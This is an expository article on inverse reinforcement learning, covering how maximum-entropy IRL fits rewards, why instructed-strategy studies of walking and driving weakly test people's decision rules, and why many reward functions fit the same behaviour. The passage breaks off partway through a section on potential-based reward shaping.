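# Does inverse reinforcement learning capture how people really decide, and how can that be tested?

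## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and when is that a person's decision rule?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. It takes a record of choices made in sequence, such as the turns a driver takes on the way home, and returns a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies the rewards and the computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

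Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse reinforcement learning problem for control systems in 1964, and economists have been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two reasons for wanting such a method. One was to let machines learn skilled behaviour from experts. The other was "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", such as an animal or a person. A method can serve the first purpose well and fail at the second, because a car that learns from human drivers can drive well even if the method is wrong about what those drivers wanted. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, used slot machines and brain scans to study a different question, whether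 people themselves infer rewards when they watch others choose.

### A walk across a room

A woman crosses her living room to the front door every morning. Her child has left toys on the floor, which she would like to pick up on the way, and the dog has spilled its water bowl, leaving puddles. We can model the floor as a grid of squares. A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next, which here means the square she stands on and which toys are still on the floor. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring square. The *transitions* specify which state follows each action in each state. A step to the left puts her on the square to her left, unless the floor is slippery, in which case she could land on any of several squares, each with some probability.

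The reward function might give her a positive reward for reaching a toy, a negative one for stepping in a puddle, and a small negative one for every step. Later rewards usually count for less. Under this *discounting*, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a toy ten steps away is worth about a third as much as a toy at her feet.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "On this square she goes left four times in five" is part of a policy, and whether it is true depends only on what she does. A *planner* is the procedure that an analyst assumes she uses to get from rewards, and her beliefs about the transitions, to actions. Her *decision rule* is the procedure she really follows. It may not involve rewards at all. For example, she may keep to the left-hand wall out of habit. Economists use "decision rule"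 differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares the economic and machine-learning traditions, uses it as another name for the policy. In that sense, anyone who describes her behaviour correctly has already found her decision rule, and the procedure that produced the behaviour needs another name.

The planner matters because her recorded walks depend on both her rewards and her planning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that several pairs of reward function and planner can generate the same behaviour, so an analyst has to assume something about the planning before inferring any reward. Suppose she walks straight through a puddle. She does not much mind wet feet if she saw it, but she may mind a great deal if she did not.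 The standard assumption in economics is that people's beliefs about transitions are correct, and an analyst who makes it will conclude that she does not much mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states more generally that identifying the reward function correctly depends on modelling the human correctly.

### Soft-optimal choice

The simplest planner always takes the best action. It breaks down as soon as she goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday from the same square, because (ties aside) a strict maximiser would never do one of the two. Standard IRL therefore uses soft-optimal choice, also known as Boltzmann or softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

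$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\sigma\right)}$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the long-run value of that action. A larger σ makes the choice noisier. If going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1, she goes left 98% of the time when σ is 0.25, 73% when it is 1, and 56% when it is 4. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of the rewards to σ, so analysts usually fix σ at 1, and the size of the rewards then reflects how noisy the choices are.

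The long-run value adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)$$

The term *p*(*s*′ | *s*,*a*) is the probability of landing in state *s*′, and *V* is a softened maximum, close to the value of the best available action plus a little extra when several actions are good. That extra changes the predicted behaviour, as an example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows. Three routes are equally rewarding, but one branches off at once while the other two share their first stretch. With the softened maximum, each route has a probability of one third. An older variant applies the same exponential formula to values computed with an ordinary maximum, which gives the lone route a probability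 of one half and the other two a quarter each. Both planners are called softmax, but they predict different behaviour from the same reward function, so an analyst who fits them to the same walks will generally recover different rewards.

### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Ziebart and his colleagues devised what became the most popular way of fitting the rewards. The analyst first lists *features*, which are aspects of a path that might matter to the person, such as toys reached, puddles entered and steps taken. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the analyst has to find the weights.

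1. Guess the weights. All zeros will do.
2. Compute the policy that these weights imply. This means working backwards from the door, finding *V* and *Q* for every state, and turning them into probabilities with the formula above.
3. Work out how many toys, puddles and steps an imaginary walker with that policy would meet on an average crossing. These are the expected feature counts.
4. Compare them with the average counts from the woman's real crossings. Raise the weight of anything she meets more often than the imaginary walker does, and lower the weight of anything she meets less often, in proportion to the gap.
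5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the two sets of counts match.

In symbols, each round replaces the weights θ with θ + α(*f* − *f*~θ~), where *f* contains her average counts, *f*~θ~ contains the imaginary walker's average counts, and α is a step size.

For example, suppose there are just two routes to the door, equally long, with one toy on the left-hand route, and ignore discounting. She goes left on 80% of mornings, so she meets 0.8 toys per crossing on average. With a toy weight of zero, the imaginary walker takes each route half the time and meets 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 0.3, and the walker now goes left 57% of the time. The next round raises the weight to 0.53 and the walker goes left 63% of the time. The weight settles at 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, where the walker goes left on 80% of mornings, as she does.

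The method is named after the rule it uses to break ties. Many patterns of walking would produce the same average counts, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the algorithm this way, using a later version that also handles random transitions. Their derivation introduces the weights as penalty terms that force the counts to match, without referring to what the person wants. They interpret the weights as a reward function only afterwards, because the resulting equations look like those of ordinary planning, and they call this interpretation "(somewhat) justified". The same weights are also the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning they make the recorded choices most probable if the person is soft-optimal.

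The interpretation depends largely on that "if". The analyst chooses the states, the transitions, the features, the planner and usually the discount factor, and estimates only the weights from the data. The fitting stops when the counts match, so the match cannot be evidence that the weights mean anything. In the two-route case, 1.39 is the natural logarithm of the 4-to-1 odds, and it would have been the same if she had never noticed the toy and merely liked the left-hand wall.

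### Three readings of "captures the decision rule"

A researcher who reports that a recovered reward captures how people decide may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The *predictive claim* is that the fitted model predicts new choices made under the same conditions. Researchers test it by fitting the model to some of the choices and checking how well it predicts the rest. Ziebart and his colleagues did this with GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each road segment by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes, fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. By a stricter measure,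 53.0% of trips matched the prediction over at least 90% of their distance, against 43.1% for the fastest-route model.

This claim is enough for route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters, using trips from a two-week period split by date into fitting and test sets. The model exactly matched 15.9% more drivers' routes than a baseline of the fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties, and 24.1% more routes for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For drivers, exact matches rose from about 43 in 100 to about 50. The team wanted a reward function largely for engineering reasons, because a planner can store a number for every road in advance and then search quickly for a route between any two places.

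An example from Barnes and colleagues shows that predicting routes correctly implies little about what drivers want. A road in Nottingham has a gate that never closes. Because of the gate, the map wrongly listed the road as private, which gave it a large penalty, but drivers used it anyway. The fitted model put a large positive reward on the gated segment, which offset the penalty and produced the right route. The reward corrected a map error and is not evidence that drivers like the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences, though this hardly matters for a navigation service.

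The stronger *structural claim* is that the fitted reward and planner also predict choices after the environment or the payoffs change. Economists need this because governments ask about untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same preferences would lead to under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast required estimating preferences, because a description of how Danes buy cars under the present tax does not show what they would do under a different one. The forecast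 is reliable only if preferences don't change with the tax and the estimates are correct. Estimates that fit the data can still be wrong, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour and only some of them predict correctly after a change.

The model therefore has to be tested by forecasting choices under changed conditions and comparing the forecast with what people then do. Accurately predicting held-back choices from the old conditions is not enough. In the living-room example, one would move the toy to the right-hand route. The fitted weight implies that she will now go right on 80% of mornings. If she is just following the left-hand wall, she will keep turning left, and the model will be wrong four times in five despite having predicted her choices perfectly for months.

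The *process claim* is that the person represents something like the recovered reward and uses it to choose. Psychologists and psychiatrists rely on this claim when, as Kim and colleagues describe, they fit a model to someone's choices and take its parameters to measure hidden traits such as impulsivity or sensitivity to reward. Kim and colleagues themselves infer how far ahead people look when crossing a simulated road or overtaking on a simulated highway, and relate the result to questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity. They also report that parameters from laboratory tasks often correlate only weakly with questionnaires and change from one session to the next, which is a reason for caution about the wider practice.

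Choices alone support the process claim only weakly, because different decision processes can lead to the same kind of choice probabilities. Gleave and Toyer read the randomness in the soft-optimal formula as mistakes by someone trying to do the best thing. Economists assume instead that the person always takes the best action, but that the analyst can't see some of what she cares about that day. Rawat and Rust mention a third derivation, by Matějka and McKay, in which a similar formula for one-off choices comes from people limiting the effort they put into gathering information. An analyst can also make a larger error about the process, such as crediting people with unlimited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises the possibility that, even then, a sensible reward function always exists that captures their behaviour well enough. In that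 paper's own simulation, the standard method did not find one, and its fitted policy departed clearly from the original. But analysts can't rely on a wrong model of planning to produce such a visible mismatch. Support for the process claim therefore has to come partly from evidence other than choices, such as where people look, how long they hesitate or what happens in their brains.

A successful test of the structural claim is not enough to tell how the woman decides either. If she follows the toy to the right-hand route, she may be weighing toys against wet feet, or she may have a habit of heading for whatever toy she sees first.

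AI alignment researchers, who want machines to act on what people value, depend on the structural claim and often on the process claim as well. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose to learn a reward function that captures a user's intentions and then train a machine to maximise it. Demonstrations of the kind IRL uses are one of several sources of feedback in their scheme. The scheme is attractive because it separates what to achieve from how to achieve it, so a more capable machine can pursue the same ends by better means. But the reward function then has to be right in situations the user never faced, and with a planner unlike the user's own. In principle, a reward function that gave the right answer in every new situation would be enough, whatever went on in the user's head. Confidence that a learned reward function will do this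 seems to rest on the belief that it represents something the user really wants.

### Two ways of checking

Many studies of IRL with human subjects use *instructed-strategy validation*. The experimenter tells people which strategy to follow, such as "collect the toys and ignore the puddles", records what they do, and checks whether the recovered reward matches the instruction, with a large weight on toys and almost none on puddles. In *hypothesis-testing validation*, the researcher states in advance a result that would count against the reward-based account, then collects data that could produce it.

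When people obey an instruction to collect toys, their toy counts go up, and step 4 of the algorithm raises the toy weight whenever the toy count is higher than the imaginary walker's. A match between the fitted weights and the instruction therefore shows that people complied, that the features were suitable and that the fitting works. But the same match would appear whether people weighed toys against puddles or walked to the nearest toy and then to the next, and it doesn't show how they cross the room when nobody has told them what to want. A mismatch would not count against the reward account either, because the experimenter could attribute it to people misunderstanding the instruction. A hypothesis test could place a single toy on the left-hand route, close to where the woman starts, and two toys further along the right-hand one. At 1.39 per toy, the fitted reward implies that she will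 go right on 80% of mornings, while a rule of heading for the nearest toy implies that she will go left. The prediction has to be written down before she sets out, because if she goes left, a defender of the reward account can say that a second toy is worth less to her than the first.

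## What do studies with instructed strategies show?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, ran an experiment close to the living-room example with 25 undergraduates at the University of Texas. Each student wore a headset showing a virtual room, 8.5 metres by 7.3, and walked across it while trackers recorded their eye, head and body movements. A grey path led across the floor to a green disk. The room also contained 12 blue spheres as targets and 12 red cubes as obstacles. An object vanished when the student walked into it.

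Every student crossed the room four times under each of four instructions. Task 1 was to follow the path, Task 2 to follow it and avoid the obstacles, Task 3 to follow it and collect the targets, and Task 4 to do all three. The experimenters asked the students to walk normally while giving some priority to whatever the instruction named. They did not pay for good performance, but walking into a target set off a fanfare in Tasks 3 and 4, and walking into an obstacle set off a buzzer in Tasks 2 and 4. Objects that the instruction left out made only a soft pop. Everyone did the tasks in order from 1 to 4, with a new layout of the path and objects on every crossing.

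### A value that fades with distance

A standard planner needs a value for every state. With 24 objects that can each be present or gone, this room has nearly 17 million states for every spot on the floor, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone entering a new room computes anything of the kind. They use a *modular* model, which splits the task into following the path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles, values each part separately and adds up the results:

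$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} r_n\,\gamma_n^{\,d_{nm}(s,a)}$$

Here *n* runs over the three parts and *m* over the objects in each part, with the path treated as a string of waypoints. The reward *r*~n~ is positive for targets and waypoints and negative for obstacles. Each part has its own discount factor γ~n~, and *d*~nm~ is the distance to the object after the walker takes action *a*. The walker chooses among 16 directions by the soft-optimal formula. In Task 4, for example, the average discount factor for obstacles was 0.679, so an obstacle five units away has 14% of the influence it would have at zero distance. The path's discount factor was 0.936, so a waypoint five units away keeps 72% of its influence.

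The researchers took a student's four crossings under one instruction and fitted the three rewards and three discount factors to three of the crossings by maximum likelihood. They then used the fitted values to predict the fourth crossing, which had a different layout.

This formula values each object as if the walker would head straight for it and the others were not there. It therefore leaves out most of what "planning" usually means, such as working out the best order in which to collect two targets. Zhang and colleagues connect it to the artificial potential field, a method of steering robots in which goals attract and obstacles repel. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, had criticized earlier models of human walking that relied on such forces, because it was unclear what the forces corresponded to in the walker. Calling the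 force a discounted reward gives it a meaning, but the same formula would also describe a walker who is simply drawn to nearby blue objects and repelled by nearby red ones.

### What changed with the instructions

On average, the estimated weights changed as the instructions would suggest. Obstacles had a higher weight when the students had to avoid them, and targets had a higher weight when the students had to collect them. The path had a fairly high weight throughout.

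Obstacles also kept some weight when nobody had asked the students to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from real obstacles, which hurt. This is the nearest the experiment comes to measuring an uninstructed preference. The evidence from Task 1 is cleaner than the evidence from Task 3, because by Task 3 the students had just spent four crossings listening for the buzzer. (The researchers mention a related experiment that varied the order and found no obvious effect.)

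The most persuasive result comes from comparing tasks. For each student, the researchers combined the obstacle weight from Task 2, the target weight from Task 3 and the average of the two path weights, then compared this combination with the weights they had estimated separately in Task 4. The table gives averages over the 25 students, with obstacle rewards shown as absolute values and the three rewards scaled to sum to one.

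| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, combined from Tasks 2 and 3 | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Reward, estimated in Task 4 | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |
| Discount factor, combined from Tasks 2 and 3 | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Discount factor, estimated in Task 4 | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |

The rewards differ by at most 0.01, well within their standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03. They could easily have differed more, because students busy collecting targets might have stopped paying attention to obstacles, which would have lowered the obstacle weight in Task 4. So this comparison, unlike the match between weights and instructions, was a test the model had some chance of failing.

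Comparing the two sets of weights is still some way from a proper hypothesis test. Zhang and colleagues report the stability as an observation and don't say they predicted it. The averages could also match if some students' weights rose while others' fell. A more demanding test would have used the Task 2 and 3 weights to forecast the Task 4 walks, then scored the forecast against what people did. Simple counts show a similar pattern, since the students collected about as many targets whether or not they also had to avoid obstacles. Someone with one habit for approaching things and another for dodging them would show the same independence.

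Another limit is that the weights were stable across tasks only for things the instruction named. This matters more for understanding how people decide when left alone, because the weights on things the instruction left out come closest to what people want without being told.

### How much the fitted rewards added

Zhang and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction a student took and the direction the model chose from the same spot. Random guessing would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. The table shows the average error for four of the agents they compared.

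| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Bayesian IRL method, no modules | 53.87° | 53.37° | 59.86° | 51.09° |
| Rewards fitted, all discount factors fixed at 0.99 | 18.19° | 27.63° | 28.61° | 31.63° |
| Rewards fixed at +1, −1 or 0, discount factors fitted | 17.66° | 27.66° | 29.97° | 29.80° |
| Full model, both fitted | 17.94° | 27.39° | 26.98° | 27.65° |

The third agent took its rewards straight from the instruction sheet: plus one for anything the students had to follow or collect, minus one for anything they had to avoid, and zero for the rest. In Tasks 1 and 2 it did about as well as the full model. Zhang and colleagues write above their table that the full model outperforms all the others, but in Task 1 this agent has the lower error. In Tasks 3 and 4 it was 2 to 3 degrees worse, so the fitted rewards did contribute something there. In Task 4 they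 gave a target less than half the weight of an obstacle or the path, which an agent whose rewards are all the same size can't reflect. The full model also came closest to the number of objects that people hit over a whole crossing.

So anyone who knew the instruction and fitted the discount factors could have achieved most of the accuracy in predicting single steps. The older Bayesian method did much worse, but largely for computational reasons, because it had to approximate a huge state space from a few hundred recorded steps. Its failure is therefore little evidence about how people walk.

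### Checks with a known answer

Rothkopf and Ballard had introduced the modular method five years earlier and tested it without human data. They gave a simulated walker, or avatar, weights for approaching targets, avoiding obstacles and staying on a walkway, setting them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance. They let it learn to walk, recorded its steps, and checked whether the method returned the weights they had chosen. This check is called *parameter recovery*.

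Rothkopf and Ballard ran 100 simulations for each combination of weights, which summed to one and varied in steps of 0.1. With the better version of the method, the typical error was below 0.15 for almost every combination. This version included a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and they set its strength to the value that gave the smallest error against the true weights. Researchers can't do this with people, whose true weights are unknown. The method also used the same description of the room and list of goals as the avatar. Rothkopf and Ballard acknowledge that this may seem restrictive, though it is the usual assumption in IRL.

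One result from the simulations does bear on people. An avatar whose reward depended only on obstacles took widely varying paths, yet a single set of weights produced them all. Rothkopf and Ballard conclude that irregular behaviour can come from a simple goal, and that a model of the average path would miss it. That is a good reason to try a reward-based model. But the avatar was modular because they built it that way, so recovering its weights could not show that people are modular too. Zhang and colleagues also recovered the weights well in a similar simulation before studying their students.

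Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a known answer in a study with people, because it was lying on the floor. Sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal, around an obstacle. The researchers had already fitted a reward function to walks across the empty space, and it amounted to a preference for short routes. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and asked which squares must be off limits to explain the new walks:

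1. Predict where people would walk if nothing were in the way.
2. Among the squares that no volunteer entered, find the one that the largest share of the predicted walks would cross, and mark it as forbidden.
3. Predict again with that square closed, and repeat until closing another square barely improves the match with the real walks.

The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as blocked. Because these errors are reported, the test is more informative than checking whether a set of weights looks right. The false alarms illustrate how the method can mistake a square that nobody happened to cross for one that nobody may cross. The result doesn't show how people chose their routes, because someone who compares whole routes and someone who walks straight ahead and swerves late could both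 reveal where the obstacle was.

### Driving on request

According to the literature review in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), driving styles have been a popular test since Abbeel and Ng (2004) taught a program five of them on a simulated highway. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they aimed for a program that performs about as well as the expert, and warned that it might never recover the expert's reward function.

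In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) fitted rewards to simulator drives by three kinds of human driver: an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. Their features included speed and the areas in front of, behind and beside other cars. The aggressive driver's fitted reward was high in front of other cars, and the tailgater's was high behind them. Because the true rewards were unknown, Levine and Koltun compared the driving statistics of programs that used the fitted rewards with those of human drives they had held back. The aggressive program averaged 158.1 km/h, and the human averaged 158.2. The tailgating program matched less closely. It averaged 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3, and it spent no time just in front of another car, where the human spent 7 seconds.

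Comparisons like these test the predictive claim, but only through summary measures. Inspecting the learned reward adds little, because you can already tell from a description like "cuts off other cars" which feature will have a high weight. Researchers were slow to go beyond such comparisons. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) used an IRL-based driver model as its test case partly because nobody had validated models of this type before.

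Two driving projects show how strongly people respond to such instructions, though neither recovers a reward function. For *STAGE* (2026), a system that generates driving in a chosen style, the researchers told drivers to display different styles and used a simulator because aggressive driving on real roads would be dangerous. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people with ordinary driving licences drove a simulator under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, while the researchers watched to make sure they complied. When the car was moving, the aggressive drives were 90% faster than the conservative ones. Speed alone could distinguish these two styles, so a reward function that distinguishes them has passed an easy test.

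Leaving out the instruction does not solve the problem by itself. *HAD-Gen* (2025) sorted 10,080 recorded vehicles into groups with a clustering algorithm, named the groups by how much high-risk driving each contained, and then fitted a reward function to each group. The rewards differed, with the aggressive group's tolerating more risk, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method reflects the diversity of real driving. But a group named for its risky driving was always likely to get a risk-tolerant reward, and the aggressive group contained only seven vehicles.

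### What compliance can explain

In all the instructed studies, people were trying to do what someone had asked of them. Psychologists usually worry about subtle *demand characteristics*, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to see. In these studies, the cue was the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues' students did not know the purpose of the study, but they learned everything relevant from a buzzer and the instruction to "avoid the obstacles". The model's three weights corresponded to the three things named in the instructions.

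A recent robotics study shows what naming a feature does to behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a problem that any teacher of robots faces. Someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug across a table, and the mug passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop, or they do care and were too busy keeping the mug upright. The study's model gives these possibilities separate numbers:

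$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here τ is a whole movement of the arm and φ~i~(τ) is the amount of feature *i* in it, such as closeness to the laptop. The weight θ~i~ is how much the person wants that feature, and β~i~ is how consistently they attend to it. The movements depend only on the product of the two, so you can't tell from them whether a person wants a feature strongly but attends to it little, or the reverse. Likewise, a higher obstacle weight in Task 2 could mean that the students in the virtual room minded obstacles more, or that they were watching out for them more.

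Merker and colleagues gave 12 people four objectives for guiding a real robot arm: keep a mug upright, near the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The robot then asked for more demonstrations, either with no explanation, after showing what it had learned so far, or by naming the objective it was unsure about. Although participants already knew all four objectives, when the robot named one they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it, and their movements became more variable on the others.

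The recovered reward improved after demonstrations with a named objective only under a weighting that assumes people attended to that objective. With this weighting, the reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale; without it, the reward got worse by 0.017. In the other two conditions, the reward got worse by 0.018 and 0.016. When the same weighting was used in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues are open about this, and the assumption is reasonable when the aim is to teach a robot, since the robot has just directed the person's attention. But a study of how people decide would be assuming part of what it is meant to find out.

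The match between weights and instructions still has some value, because if the weights in Zhang and colleagues' study had not changed with the instructions, there would be little reason to trust the method with the subtler differences between people given no instructions. But applying the result to those people means assuming that they choose by the same procedure as people who were instructed, and the virtual-room study had no uninstructed condition that could test this.

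### Making the check harder to pass

One easy way to improve these studies is to hide the instruction from the analyst. Even an honest analyst who knows that a walk came from Task 2 can keep adjusting the features or the grid size until the obstacle weight looks right. Zhang and colleagues chose a grid size of 0.572 metres because it gave the best results, although they report that anything from 0.3 to 0.9 metres worked about as well.

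Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, devised a method that could do the blind sorting. It starts with several randomly chosen reward functions and calculates how likely each recorded path is to have come from each one. It then refits each reward function, giving the most weight to the paths most likely to have come from it, and repeats both steps. The method doesn't use the labels, so an experimenter could hide them until the sorting was finished and then count how many paths were sorted correctly.

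*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) describes a similar exercise with 50 simulated drives, half aggressive and half evasive. The researchers expected two groups but got five, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two largest groups corresponded to the two styles, and the other three, with ten drives in total, matched neither. These counts are more informative than a plot of two sensible-looking reward functions.

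Zhang and colleagues' experiment had 400 crossings to sort into four tasks, and guessing would get about 100 right. A more useful baseline than guessing is a sorter that only counts how many targets and obstacles the person hit. If this sorter does as well as one that uses the reward function, the reward function was not needed to recognise the instruction.

Another repair is to give instructions about something that isn't one of the model's features. An experimenter could tell some people to stay close to the left-hand wall, then fit the model with only its three weights, for paths, targets and obstacles. If most of the targets are on the left, the target weight will go up, and these people will appear keen to collect targets. Ideally, the model's predictions would also get worse, which would alert the analyst. Zhang and colleagues propose using prediction error as a sign that other factors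 are at work, and the wall instruction would test whether that sign is strong enough to notice.

Alternatively, the instruction can set the goal but leave open what the researchers want to measure. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), ten people in a driving game had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. The researchers inferred each person's attitude to risk, which the instructions didn't mention, and tested the fitted model on a later phase of the game. Compliance with the instructions can explain why the participants followed the car, but not so easily why some of them took more risks than others.

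The most important addition would be a *negative control*, a condition in which there is no goal to find. The experimenter would give people a rule unrelated to any goal, such as alternating left and right, and the analyst would run IRL on their choices as usual.

Suppose the woman in the living room strictly alternates between the left-hand and right-hand routes from one morning to the next. She goes left half the time, so the fitted toy weight is zero, and the analyst concludes that she doesn't care about toys. That reward function is sensible, but it misses how she chooses. The fitted model treats each morning as a coin toss, although anyone who knew yesterday's route could predict today's with certainty.

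Or suppose that someone walks through a grid of streets, turning left at one junction and right at the next. If they start out heading north, then after five blocks north and five west they have taken one of the 252 shortest routes to that corner. If the corner is among the analyst's features, IRL will give it a large reward. It's plausible that they wanted to get to the corner, but they were only following the turning rule. A reward for reaching the corner would make all 252 routes equally likely, so the fact that this person takes the same one every time is evidence against that explanation. An analyst who inspects only the reward function will miss this evidence.

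A plausible recovered reward is good evidence that a person was pursuing a goal only if goal-free rules rarely produce one. Suppose that judges who don't know which rule anyone followed find the recovered reward plausible for 95 in 100 people who were pursuing a goal and for 90 in 100 who were following a goal-free rule. A plausible reward then raises the odds that a person was pursuing a goal by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the second figure were 10 in 100, the factor would be 9.5. Zhang and colleagues did not include a goal-free condition, so the rate for goal-free rules in their virtual room is unknown.

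## How can a reward function fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong?

When a reward function fits badly, as it did for the walker who alternated turns, the analyst at least has a warning that something is missing. That warning disappears if the analyst may give every action in every state its own reward. Some reward function will then fit, and usually a great many will, even if the analyst knows the planner, the transitions and the discount factor exactly. (Doubt about the planner only adds to the candidates.)

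### A reward that always fits

Suppose a man throws a die every morning and walks to work by the left-hand road unless he throws a six. He doesn't care which road he takes. An analyst who sees him go left five times in six can still find a reward function that makes him soft-optimal, by setting each reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

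Going left gets ln(5/6), or −0.18, and going right gets ln(1/6), or −1.79. The formulas for *Q* and *V* given earlier, with σ fixed at 1, show why this works for any soft-optimal policy.

1. Guess that the long-run value *V* is zero in every state.
2. The future then adds nothing to any action, so *Q*(*s*,*a*) is just log π(*a* | *s*).
3. *V* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*Q*) over the actions. That sum is now the sum of the choice probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The guess was right.
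4. The soft-optimal formula turns *Q* back into exp(log π(*a* | *s*)), which is the observed probability.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives this short proof. Rawat and Rust call the result a "trivial estimator". The result requires only that every action has some chance of being chosen, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

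The four steps don't depend on the transitions or the discount factor, so an analyst with the wrong map of the town and the wrong idea of the man's patience would get the same perfect fit. The log-probability reward is *behavioural cloning*, which means predicting actions directly from situations with no reward function, written in the notation of rewards. So when the reward function is unrestricted, a perfect fit in one environment is guaranteed and is no evidence that the person has a reward function. A model with only a few adjustable numbers, like the six that described each student in the virtual room, can fit badly, so a good fit is some evidence for the model.

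### Two doors

Ordinary reward functions can be just as hard to tell apart as ones that may look contrived, such as the log-probability reward. For example, suppose a woman enters a hall with two doors each day. The left door leads to room X and the right door to room Y, and she stays in whichever room she enters for the rest of the day. She goes left on 80% of days. This example ignores discounting.

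One analyst proposes a *room reward*, in which being in X is worth ln 4 (about 1.39) and everything else is worth 0. Another proposes a *left-door reward*, in which going through the left door is worth ln 4 whatever is behind it, perhaps because the right door sticks. Under either reward, the left door has a long-run value of ln 4 and the right door has a long-run value of 0, so both predict that she goes left 80% of the time.

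If the rooms are swapped so that the left door leads to Y, the room reward predicts that she will go left 20% of the time, while the left-door reward still predicts 80%. The table adds two other reward functions that fit her choices in the original hall equally well.

| Reward function | Going left | Going right | Being in X | Being in Y | Goes left before the swap | Goes left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
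| Room | 0 | 0 | ln 4 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Left-door | ln 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Half of each | ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Log-probability | ln 0.8 | ln 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The predictions can be more extreme than these. If being in X is worth ln 16 and she dislikes the left door by ln 4, she still goes left 80% of the time in the original hall, but less than 2% of the time after the swap. An analyst can get any prediction between 0 and 100% by dividing the ln 4 differently between the door and the room, and more observations of her in the original hall would not narrow this range.

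### Potential-based shaping

All four rows of the table are versions of one another under a transformation that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, called *potential-based reward shaping*. Choose any function *h* that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

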